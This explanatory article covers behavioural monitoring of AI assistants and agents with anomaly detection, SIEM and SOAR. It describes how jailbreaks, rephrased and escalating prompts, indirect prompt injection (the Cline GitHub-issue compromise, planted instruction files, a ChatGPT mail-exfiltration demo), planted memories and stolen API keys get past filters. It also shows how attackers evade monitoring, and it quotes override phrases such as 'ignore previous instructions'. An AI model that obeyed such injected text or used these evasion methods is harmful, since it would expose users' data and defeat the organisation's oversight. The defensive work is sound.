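# Behavioural monitoring of AI deployments: catching attacks that filters miss with anomaly detection, SIEM and SOAR

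## What behavioural monitoring adds to filters

Behavioural monitoring is a security practice in which an organisation records what its users, accounts and machines do, works out what is normal for each, and investigates departures from it. The idea dates from 1980, but applying it to chatbots and to AI agents (AI models that act through tools such as a mailbox or a database) is much newer. Organisations that run these systems usually rely on filters, or guardrails, which judge one piece of text at a time by fixed rules or a fixed classifier.

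Some attacks pass every filter but still change how an account or an agent behaves. For example, an account that has asked for meeting summaries all year may start asking, one question at a time, what the assistant can retrieve from the payroll folder. Each question looks harmless by itself, but behavioural monitoring can detect the change in the account's pattern of requests. Monitoring also produces many false alarms, because even a low error rate adds up over a large volume of normal activity, and much of the practical work goes into keeping their number down.

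### The path of a request

When an employee asks a company assistant to summarise a report, the request first goes to a gateway, a server between the users and the model that identifies the user and passes the text on. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026) presents a design, built and tested, in which the application then assembles the model's context by retrieving relevant documents and connecting to outside services where the task needs them. The model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved documents as one run of text. It produces either an answer or a tool call, which is an instruction to take an action such as searching a mailbox. After a tool call, the application performs the action and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. This can happen many times before the employee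 gets an answer.

A filter can sit at any point in this path. It usually sits at the gateway and screens incoming requests, but an organisation can also screen retrieved documents, tool results and finished answers. The filter evaluates each item without considering the same user's earlier activity.

Attackers exploit this in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the user didn't write. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why filters struggle with such attacks. Developers can prevent SQL injection, which inserts an attacker's commands into a database query, because a database treats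 commands and data as different things. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. If a filter blocks a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Alshammari and Alsaleh's keyword filter missed 414 of 900 attacks, though this is only one test.

David C's main remedy is to limit what the system can do, using ordinary code that the model cannot bypass, with monitoring to address the risk that remains. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failed tool calls along the way can reveal the attempt early. However, an attack that works the first time leaves no failed attempts to detect.

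### The security operations centre and its tools

In a large organisation, the team that would notice such a trail is the security operations centre (SOC), which watches for attacks and handles them. It depends on two kinds of software.

A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from many sources across a network, searches them together and raises alerts. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the system compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules to pick out events that may belong together. Most of the value comes from combining events. For example, a hundred failed logins from the same user within a minute suggest that someone is guessing a password, which a single failed login would not.

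A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system responds to alerts by running a playbook, a predefined sequence of steps, some automatic and some needing a person's approval. A playbook might cut a machine off from the network or revoke a user's credentials. Both SIEM and SOAR systems need ongoing maintenance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that staff who face a flood of false alerts begin to miss the real ones, and that a badly configured SOAR may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident and shut down a service that people need.

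None of this helps with an AI application whose logs never reach the SIEM. Alshammari and Alsaleh complain that tools for securing language models tend to have their own consoles and alerts, so an analyst cannot connect a suspicious series of prompts with, for example, failed logins on the same account. According to Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises* (2026), the SIEM vendor Exabeam now puts prompts, tool calls and actions from one commercial AI service on a single timeline and looks for drift in agents' behaviour. Alshammari and Alsaleh's claim that no existing system feeds into enterprise SIEM platforms is therefore out of date, if it was ever right, but the problem remains for any organisation that has not connected its own assistant.

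### Profiles of users, machines and agents

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) set out the founding idea of behavioural monitoring. Computer centres of the time kept audit trails, records of who had used what, largely for billing. The report proposed using them to compute a "normal" range of activity for each user and looking for activity outside it. The method was best suited to catching a masquerader, someone who logs in with another person's valid password. Access controls can't stop this intruder because the login looks legitimate. But the intruder's activity is added to the account owner's, so it should show up as use at odd hours, at an odd frequency, in odd volumes or on unfamiliar files.

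The same report acknowledged the method's limits. An employee who misuses legitimate access a little at a time may never leave the normal range, and someone who gains control of the machine itself can switch off the recording. If a user normally works at any hour of any day, no hour can count as abnormal, so a baseline works better the more regular its subject's behaviour is.

*IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a working prototype at the research institute SRI International that learned the behaviour patterns of users and remote computers and flagged deviations as they happened. IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* dates the field of user behavior analytics to the early 2010s, when organisations recognised that defences at the network's edge did little against threats working through legitimate accounts. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits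 the research firm Gartner with coining "user and entity behavior analytics" in 2015. The added "entity" covers servers, routers and other devices.

AI agents are the newest entity on the list. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, makes an argument that Anderson's firm would have recognised. He says permissions determine whether an agent may open a document store, but are little help in judging whether it makes sense for this agent to open it now. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (TechRadar, 2026), by Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, points out that baselines for people do not carry over to agents, because an agent may properly work at three in the morning and call dozens of services within seconds. Hunt and Whitelaw both work for companies that sell products of this kind, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, but Whitelaw's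 practical point holds. This is the 1980 difficulty again, except that working hours are now useless as a signal. The remaining signals are which tools an agent calls, in what order and on whose data.

In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with five partner agencies on adopting AI agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the guidance also calls for continuous monitoring and logging of agents' behaviour and tool use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, found that agents topped security teams' plans for spending on behavioural security, but many of the same teams were struggling to establish what normal agent activity is.

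*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares the two detection strategies behind all these systems. Signature detection searches for behaviour defined in advance as bad. It is quick and reliable on known attacks but weak on new ones. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given subject as suspect. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones, but it takes more computing, and a patient attacker can gradually train the system to accept bad behaviour as normal.

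A filter resembles signature detection, because someone has decided in advance what dangerous text looks like. Monitoring uses both signature detection and anomaly detection. One of Alshammari and Alsaleh's SIEM rules fires when a session contains more than three phrases such as "override system prompt" within a minute, which is a signature spread over several requests. Another fires when a session's refusal rate is far from the baseline, which is anomaly detection. Both rules rely on a record of earlier requests, which a filter lacks.

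### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical company assistant has 500 users who each make 20 requests a day, or 10,000 in total. Its filter normally fires on 0.5% of requests, or 50 a day. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, there are ten attacks a day. Even if all ten set off the filter, the other 40 triggers come from harmless requests, so investigating every trigger is impractical. The trigger rate for each user is more informative. An average user sets off the filter once in ten days, so someone who sets it off six times in one morning is worth investigating, even though each trigger alone means little.

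Now add a detector to catch what the filter misses. Four quantities describe how it will do:

- Recall (R) is the share of attacks that it flags.
- The false-positive rate (F) is the share of harmless activity that it flags.
- Prevalence (π) is the share of all activity that is an attack.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

Tests of a detector usually report R and F. The analyst who has to read the alerts cares about precision, and precision depends on prevalence as well. Out of all activity, a share π consists of attacks, and the detector flags a fraction R of those, giving πR true alerts. The remaining share, 1−π, is harmless, and the detector flags a fraction F of it, giving (1−π)F false ones. Hence:

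precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F)

If a detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, and π = 0.001, the formula gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. For the company, that means the SOC receives about 109 alerts a day, nine of them real. The table varies one quantity at a time from this case.

| Case, at 10,000 requests a day | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
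|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.9, F = 1%, π = 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Recall raised to 1 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| F cut to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| F cut to 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prevalence of 1 in 50,000 | 0.18 | 100 | 0.2% |

When attacks are rare, even perfect recall barely raises the share of alerts that are real, so improving that share depends almost entirely on cutting the false-positive rate, F. As a rule of thumb, half the alerts are real only once F has fallen to about πR, where π is the share of events that are attacks and R is recall.

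Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. His example was a small installation with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, the prevalence in the last row of the table. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. He found that the anomaly detectors in published tests had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to the required rate, though he doubted how well that result would generalise. From research on industrial plant operators, he inferred that people would stop trusting a detector if even half its alarms were false.

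He acknowledged that his prevalence figure was an assumption, and the company's one in 1,000 is an assumption too. Published test results do not give a better figure, because researchers fill their test sets with attacks. In Alshammari and Alsaleh's set, 82% of the prompts were malicious, and they caution that their 97% precision does not describe live traffic.

The result also depends on what counts as one item of activity. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event. Suppose the company's detector gives one verdict per user per day instead of one per request, so that there are 500 items. If ten different people make the ten attacks, prevalence is 2%, and the same R and F would yield nine true alerts and about five false ones, a precision of 65%. If one persistent attacker makes all ten, precision is 15%, still nearly double the original figure.

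The 1% false-positive rate has to hold for each user's whole day. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of requests and flags any user with at least one flagged request. If innocent users send 20 requests a day, it would flag about 18% of them, or about 90 people. The gain is real only if the detector measures something about the day as a whole, such as how many requests the model refused.

These constraints determine the order of work. The company has to record what users and agents do before it can set baselines, and it needs baselines before it can detect departures from them and send meaningful alerts. Automated response comes last, because a playbook that blocked a user on every alert from the 8% detector would lock out about eleven innocent people for each attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in its companion guidance for executives, likewise advises getting a SIEM to alert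 accurately before considering a SOAR.

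## Attacks that filters miss and the traces they leave

A filter checks a text without information about the session or user behind it, or about what will happen once the model acts on it. The same instruction, "Install this package", is routine for an agent that builds software and alarming for one that sorts bug reports.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that attacks on agents often do harm by combining actions the agent is permitted to take, so no single action is at fault. Chu also sorts attacks by how long they last. Some finish within one call to the model, some need a whole session, and some continue across sessions, for example through instructions an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory. A monitoring system that looks back only ten minutes cannot detect an attack that takes three weeks. Chu overestimates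 filters in considering them sufficient for a plain chatbot with no memory or tools, because rephrased prompts get past them there too.

### Rephrased and encoded prompts

An attacker can reword, translate or encode a forbidden request so that the filter no longer recognises it but the model still understands it. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested a filter that compared retrieved passages with known attack patterns, using 847 test cases on seven models. It cut the share of successful attacks from 73.2% to 41.0%. It reduced the success of the crudest attacks by 78%, but that of the most sophisticated by only 42%. The models were old ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so the absolute rates are out of date, but the gap between crude and sophisticated attacks is less likely to have disappeared.

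Attackers rarely know which wording will pass, so they try several. The log then shows a run of similar requests within minutes or hours, some refused by the filter or the model, and finally one that gets a full answer. Ramakrishnan and Balaji advise operators to log every time a defence fires and to treat an unusual spike as a possible attack. Encoding also leaves traces, such as odd characters or a language the user has never written in. These are weak signals in a company whose developers paste encoded configuration files into the assistant every day.

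An attacker leaves this trace only by practising on the live system. Anyone can download many popular filters, so an attacker can rehearse against a private copy and then use an attack that already works.

### Probing and gradual escalation

Other attackers spread an attack over a conversation. They begin with questions that the model answers freely and go a little further each time, using its earlier answers to make the next request seem natural. A late message may be only "expand on the third point", which is harmless on its own. If the model refuses, the attacker backs off and tries a different approach.

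Suppose the company's filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5, and an ordinary message scores 0.05. Ten messages in a row at 0.35 would all pass, but their total is 3.5, compared with 0.5 for ten ordinary messages, so a running total reveals the pattern. Other signs are reworded requests after refusals and a subject that ends up far from where it started. If the subject shifts in small steps, the monitor has to compare messages with the start of the session, because each one will look similar to the one before it.

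Probing can also take days, as in the earlier payroll folder example. Novelists, students and security staff also ask persistent questions about unpleasant subjects, and long conversations wander anyway, so a high session total justifies reading the conversation but hardly justifies locking the account.

### Indirect injection: the Cline case

Filters that screen only what users type miss indirect injections, which arrive in material the agent fetches. A filter that also checks this material may miss the planted instruction because it resembles the surrounding text. The attack shows in what the agent does next, for example when it uses a tool it rarely needs or sends data to someone the user never mentioned.

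In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, set up an agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the agent could run commands and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. An instruction hidden in the issue's title could therefore control it. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who found the flaw, traces a route from there to the company's software releases. The hijacked agent could tamper with a store of files (a cache) that it shared with the programs that published new versions, and an attacker could then steal the publishing credentials through those programs. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February 2026, and Cline merged a fix about half an hour later.

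At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), quoted on the links page skybrian-links (2026), reports that the only change from the previous release was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline revoked the token and replaced the package after about eight hours. By then, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), people had downloaded it about 4,000 times. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the package delivered no malicious code, but an attacker could have used the same route to deliver some.

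The attack left traces at least 17 days before the altered release. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that by 31 January an account called "glthub-actions", one letter away from the name of GitHub's own automation, had opened and closed several test issues on Cline's page. David C expected attackers to leave this kind of trail from their early attempts. Defenders could also have checked the agent's own record, since an agent that sorts issues has no obvious reason to tamper with a build cache. It is unclear whether anyone would have noticed in time, because popular projects attract plenty of junk issues and the account's name was chosen to look ordinary.

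TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a more recent case on a single machine, where the firm Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes and had a name that coding agents treat as a source of instructions. It contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. A filter would have had to distinguish it from the many genuine instruction files that developers write for their agents. The installation of a package that nobody had asked for is easier to recognise and would show up within minutes.

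### Tasks split over sessions or accounts

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent. At the company, one account might ask who approves large payments, a second might ask for examples of the finance director's emails, and a third might ask for a polite reminder about an overdue invoice. Each request is ordinary office work, but the answers together could be used to commit fraud. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 split their work in a similar way.

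No single session contains the signal here, so the SOC has to connect the parts through details the accounts share, such as an address or a payment card, or through the way their requests fit together. The parts may be days or weeks apart, and an attacker can easily lengthen the gaps.

Researchers have done little to measure how well any defence copes with attacks that continue across sessions. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security, published up to April 2026, and found no benchmark that tests such attacks. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a finding of none depends little on borderline cases.

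### Stolen keys and accounts

Filters fail against stolen access because the thief may not ask for anything forbidden. Often the thief wants to use expensive models at someone else's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. The thief can also bypass the filter. An application programming interface (API) key, the code that a program presents to use a service, may let its holder send requests directly to the cloud provider's models instead of through the company's gateway.

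Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an intrusion that their team at the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working credentials for an Amazon Web Services account in storage folders that the victim had left public, and used them to gain administrator rights within eight minutes. The intruder then listed the models available in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, checked whether the account was logging its model requests, found that it was not, and called nine models.

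Monitoring that relied on the text of prompts would therefore have had no data. The account's audit log, a separate record of who called which service, still showed a user listing resources across many services, checking the logging setting and calling models. Brucato and Clark treat a call to a model that nobody in the account otherwise uses as a warning sign. They also found that the intruder spread the activity over 19 identities and switched to a new network address for each request, so a rule that counted events by address would have detected almost nothing.

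In a June 2026 case with similar early signs, the security company Darktrace flagged an account that had made a type of call it had not made for at least three months (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The call came from an address in Vietnam, whereas most of the account's activity had come from Amazon's own addresses. The account then tried to list and call AI models, but failed. Elastic publishes a detection rule for a related sequence, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, which detects a long-lived key that lists the models and then calls one within 15 minutes. This combination is unusual because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials. The rule runs every ten minutes, so an intruder as fast as the one in November could have administrator rights before it fired, though the alert could still limit the bill.

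The later stage is hard to miss. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which the security company CrowdStrike saw an intruder send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google's account of an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. Each call cost almost two dollars on average, so spending may be better to monitor than request volume.

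Google describes one group that first checked its stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Volume alerts miss these tests, but a rule that looks for a new address or an unfamiliar type of call has a better chance of catching them. Attackers have also begun to automate the testing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in October and November 2026 in which AI agents stole keys, verified that they worked and pooled them to pay for further theft.

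### Bulk querying to copy a model

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The harm comes from the number of answers collected. Any one question could come from a student or a programmer, so nothing in it would justify a filter blocking it.

Copying a model leaves traces in the volume and regularity of requests. A person asks a question, reads the answer and asks something related. A copying program works through a list at a steady rate and at all hours, often with a fixed template, and seldom follows up on an answer. Its questions may cover far more subjects than any one customer would need. A thief who resells access through a stolen key can produce similar volumes, but in CrowdStrike's case the requests varied in size and went to several models, probably because they came from many customers,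 whereas a copier has reason to concentrate on the one model it wants.

A company testing its own product may also send thousands of templated questions, so the operator needs to know what the customer does. The pattern can take days or months to emerge, and longer if someone copying the model spreads the questions over many accounts.

| Attack | Why the filter passes it | Signal in the logs | Span |
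|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased or encoded prompts | The wording differs from known attacks | Similar requests in a row, with refusals before a success; unusual characters or language | Minutes to hours |
| Probing and gradual escalation | Each message is mild without the earlier ones | Refusals followed by rewordings; drift from the opening subject; high total risk score | One session, sometimes days |
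| Indirect prompt injection | The instruction arrives in fetched material and resembles it | Tool calls, recipients or commands that don't fit the task | Minutes; weeks if the attacker rehearses |
| Task split over sessions or accounts | Each part is ordinary work | Linked accounts whose requests fit together | Days to weeks |
| Stolen keys or accounts | Requests may be harmless or bypass the filter | New addresses, models or types of call; then a jump in volume and cost | Minutes to hours |
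| Bulk querying to copy a model | Each question is ordinary | High, steady, templated volume with few follow-ups | Days to months |

### Why operators cannot simply tighten the filters

A stricter filter would do little about stolen keys, split tasks or model copying, because the individual texts contain nothing for it to detect. It would catch more injections and disguised prompts, but it would also block more legitimate work. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (October 2026) measured how much legitimate work is blocked by detectors that screen the results of an agent's tool calls.

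Liu tested fifteen detectors on two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench covers customer service. Both provide the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first ran those calls with no attacker or AI model, so every result was certain to be harmless, and ran the detectors on the results. To measure detection, Liu then planted attacks in the data and repeated the calls, counting a result as injected if it differed from the clean version.

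At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless results, depending on the detector. ProtectAI v2, a small classifier released in 2024, flagged 30.1% of the harmless results in AgentDojo. Agents need several results to finish most tasks, and Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any one of them, so ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

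The jump from 30% to 69% is roughly what chance would produce. AgentDojo's 97 tasks involved 339 results, or about 3.5 per task. If each result independently has a 69.9% chance of passing, the chance that all of a task's results pass is 0.699 to the power 3.5, or about 29%, so about 71% of tasks would be blocked. By the same calculation, a much better detector, with a false-positive rate of 1% per result, would still stop about 350 of the hypothetical company's 10,000 daily requests if each needed 3.5 tool results.

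PIGuard, another of the detectors, gave its highest risk score to a harmless message confirming that a password had been updated. The format of the text also matters. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's results, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the attacks it caught. A trial on ordinary writing would not have warned the operator about false alarms, since ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages.

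An operator can instead set the threshold to flag fewer harmless results, but the filter then misses more attacks. At its default setting, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged a fifth of the harmless results. When Liu set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless results, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 95.1% on BIPIA, an older benchmark of injected emails, tables and code. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains most of the difference.

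Choosing a better detector helps more than tightening a bad one. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on the kind of text that agents handle, raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's clean results. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the BIPIA injections that told the model to perform an unrelated task. Liu regards these detection rates as upper bounds, since the attacks were fixed examples and a real attacker can adapt to the detector. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, though they could differ on a real company's messier data.

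A false alarm does much less harm when the detector only writes to a log. An operator can set the blocking threshold at a level that users will tolerate and log weaker suspicions for the SOC to combine with other signs. Logging is a better use for an oversensitive detector than blocking, provided that nobody has to investigate every entry.

### Attacks that leave little trace

The signals above depend on repetition or unusual behaviour, so they miss a single well-disguised request that gets an ordinary-looking answer. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant one carefully worded question and receives three paragraphs that the rules should have blocked. The log shows a request of normal length at a normal hour, with no filter trigger, refusal or unusual tool call. Only the content could reveal the attack, but the filter has already passed it, and any harm that follows happens outside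 the system.

An agent can do more damage in one turn, although it usually leaves slightly more evidence. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by the security firm Check Point Research. ChatGPT ran code for different accounts in separate containers, but those containers could all reach the same internal service, where an attacker could leave instructions. After the victim opened a shared conversation or used a prompt that the attacker had prepared, ChatGPT read the instructions and copied email data from the victim's connected Gmail account to the shared service for the attacker to collect. It still answered the victim's question normally, so a monitor would have needed a record of the tool calls to detect the attack. A search of the user's own mailbox would look normal in that record, and the transfer of data to the shared service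 was more suspicious. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Planted memories are hard to detect because the cause and the effect are far apart in time. Chu describes an agent that reads a malicious document during a routine search, stores a false memory and acts on it weeks later in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu also cites MINJA, a 2025 study in which researchers planted false memories through ordinary queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2%. An investigator could connect the planting to the later action only if the system recorded where each memory came from.

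Attackers can also hide some of the noisier attacks by working slowly. A thief who uses a stolen key for a few requests a day, during its owner's working hours and on the models its owner uses, may stay within the baseline indefinitely. The thief also gets much less out of the key this way, so monitoring limits the loss even when it detects nothing. Monitoring doesn't limit the loss from a single disguised request, because one success may be all the attacker needs. The remedy for that attack is to limit what the system can reach, as David C recommends. For example, an assistant with no access to the payroll folder cannot reveal its contents, however the question is worded.

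## Recording what the AI system does

A company can run a new detection rule over old logs, but it can't recover details that nobody recorded. In the intrusion that Brucato and Clark investigated, for example, nobody could later find out what the intruder had asked the models. Storing everything is also risky, because the log of a company assistant soon contains passwords, salaries and private questions.

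### Where to collect the records

The gateway is the best place to start, since one log there covers every application that uses it. *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, written by Soto for the SIEM vendor Splunk, lists what a gateway can record, including the user, the model, the tokens used, the response time and the filter's decision. Soto also says that a gateway can capture an agent's memory access and later actions if the system is "properly instrumented". That condition is important because the gateway handles traffic between the application and the model. Its log can show that the model requested a tool call, but only the tool's own server can confirm what the tool then did and under which account.

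| Source | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | User, model, text, tokens, response time, filter verdicts | What tools actually did; traffic that goes around it |
| Application | Signed-in user, retrieved documents, approvals | Requests made with a stolen key |
| Tool server | Arguments received, account used, data returned | The conversation behind the call |
| Cloud provider's audit log | Calls to the provider's models, with account and address | The text of prompts |

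### What each record needs

The log entry for an agent's tool call needs separate fields for the person who made the request, the agent that acted and the account whose credential the tool server accepted. If the log holds only the account, an analyst who finds an odd payroll search doesn't know whom to ask about it. The log also needs a session identifier to group the messages of one conversation and a trace identifier to group the recorded calls and results, because some tracing tools start a new trace for every request.

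The record should include each filter's name, version, threshold, score and verdict. *Part 3* (singhabhi, 2025) presents a sample record from Microsoft in which the result of the security check is just "PASS". Without the scores, nobody could calculate the running total that reveals gradual escalation.

Refusals need a separate log field because they often arrive as ordinary text. When OpenAI's content filter blocks a request, the application receives an error code, but when the model itself declines, it returns a sentence. Ayenson, in *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows*, finds these answers by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist", and admits that the search is brittle. A small classifier could instead label each answer as a refusal or not when the system writes the log, so the label remains after the company deletes the text.

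Token counts show how much a request cost, and an unusually long response time may mean that the agent made extra tool calls. The units of token counts need to be checked, because Ayenson's prototype fills its token fields with the number of characters, which for English text is about four times the number of tokens. The log needs to include the name, arguments and outcome of each tool call. It also needs an identifier and a hash (a short code computed from the contents) for each retrieved document, because an attacker can edit a planted document after the agent has read it.

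### One event and its matches in other logs

Suppose that the hypothetical company's assistant searches the payroll folder. The tool server and the application could together produce this event:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-17T09:42:07Z",
  "event": "tool_call",
  "user_id": "u-8f3a21",
  "agent_id": "office-assistant",
  "credential_id": "tok-93b7",
  "session_id": "s-20418",
  "trace_id": "t-77c1",
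  "host": "10.20.4.17",
  "model_version": "assistant-2026-10",
  "tool": "file_search",
  "arguments": {"folder": "/finance/payroll"},
  "retrieved_sources": ["doc-7719"],
  "result": {"status": "ok", "files": 38},
  "filter": {"name": "tool-screen", "version": "4.2",
             "threshold": 0.5, "score": 0.35, "verdict": "pass"},
  "tokens_in": 18240,
  "tokens_out": 96,
  "latency_ms": 840
}
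```

The filter passed the call, and payroll staff make such searches every day. Two other logs hold related records:

| Log | Field that matches | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | `credential_id` | At 09:31 the user signed in from an address new to the account |
| Network | `host` and `time` | At 09:42:19 the same machine sent 4 MB to an unfamiliar outside address |

A new address, a payroll search and an upload within eleven minutes justify a phone call to the employee, even though the employee may be travelling and office software uploads data all day.

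Such joins fail easily. If twenty agents run on one machine, the machine's address and the time don't identify which agent made the upload, so the network log also needs a process or container identifier. A join can also fail when the logs' clocks disagree. If the network log's clock ran 15 seconds slow, the upload would appear to come before the search.

Identifiers also have to match exactly across logs. One of singhabhi's queries looks for accounts with both failed sign-ins and failed security checks by matching the application's user field to the user name in Microsoft's sign-in log. That name normally looks like an email address, but the user in the sample record is "user_550e8400". The query would return nothing for such records, and the SOC might conclude that no accounts had both kinds of failure. A company should test each join with a known user before relying on it.

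### Putting the logs into a shared schema

Each product names its fields differently. Normalisation converts records to one set of field names and units as they enter the SIEM, so the SOC does not need a separate version of every rule for each source. Soto describes a Splunk add-on that does this for two gateways, Bifrost and LiteLLM, so one search covers tokens, cost, failures and tool calls from both.

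Two open schemas now cover AI systems. OpenTelemetry is a set of standards for how software reports its own operation, and developers use it mostly to find faults and delays. It records work as spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call. Its conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), successive versions have added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools) and for document retrieval. As of May 2026, all of these conventions had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version. The project has since moved them to a separate repository, where they have the same status according to the gateway vendor TrueFoundry. OpenObserve, another vendor, calls the parts for chat "mature", which may describe their use but is not their formal status.

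The changes can break detection rules without any error message. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should not change what they send by default. Two applications in the same company can therefore follow the guidance and still report the same fact under different names. A rule that searches for only one name will miss the other application. The company can avoid this by storing the convention's version with each event and translating field names in one place.

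The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events from any product. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI operations, including the model, the role of each message and token counts, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. The rest of the example fits existing categories. lmodel's catalogue of the schema, *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, lists Authentication for sign-ins, Network Activity for connections and API Activity for calls to services.

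OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives an example that records an agent's tool call as API Activity. The example puts the agent in the field for the acting user, so the person behind the request needs a separate field. It also labels activity number 1 "Agent Tool Use", but in OCSF's list for that category, 1 means "Create". A SIEM that reads only the number would record a file search as a "Create" event, so using a shared schema doesn't guarantee that two products will use a field the same way.

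AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026, but the ITU did not do so on time. In late August, ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed a tenth revision of the draft to match OCSF version 1.9.0, and a Russian paper filed with the ITU (2026) raised what it called critical issues with the text. Companies can use OCSF without ratification because it is open source. It makes sense for developers to send OpenTelemetry data and for the company to convert it to OCSF on its way into the SIEM. AWS reports that the maintainers of both projects have started working together, which may eventually simplify the conversion.

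### Full text or metadata only

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers by default because, as OpenObserve explains, it often contains personal information. Metadata (everything except the text) is enough to detect a stolen key, a jump in spending or an agent's first use of a tool. It is little help in detecting a conversation that drifts towards a forbidden subject or a single disguised request. Recording the text also helps investigators judge whether an alert is real and allows the company to run an improved filter over past requests.

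Some systems store a hash of each prompt instead. singhabhi describes a rule that fires when five or more users send a prompt with the same hash within an hour. Matching hashes show that two prompts are identical without revealing their text, but an attacker can easily evade the rule because changing one character produces a completely different hash. Normal use of an application with a "Summarise this meeting" button would also trigger the rule, because its users send identical prompts. The design keeps the first 80 characters of each prompt for analysts to read, but this excerpt would miss instructions placed later in the prompt or in a retrieved document.

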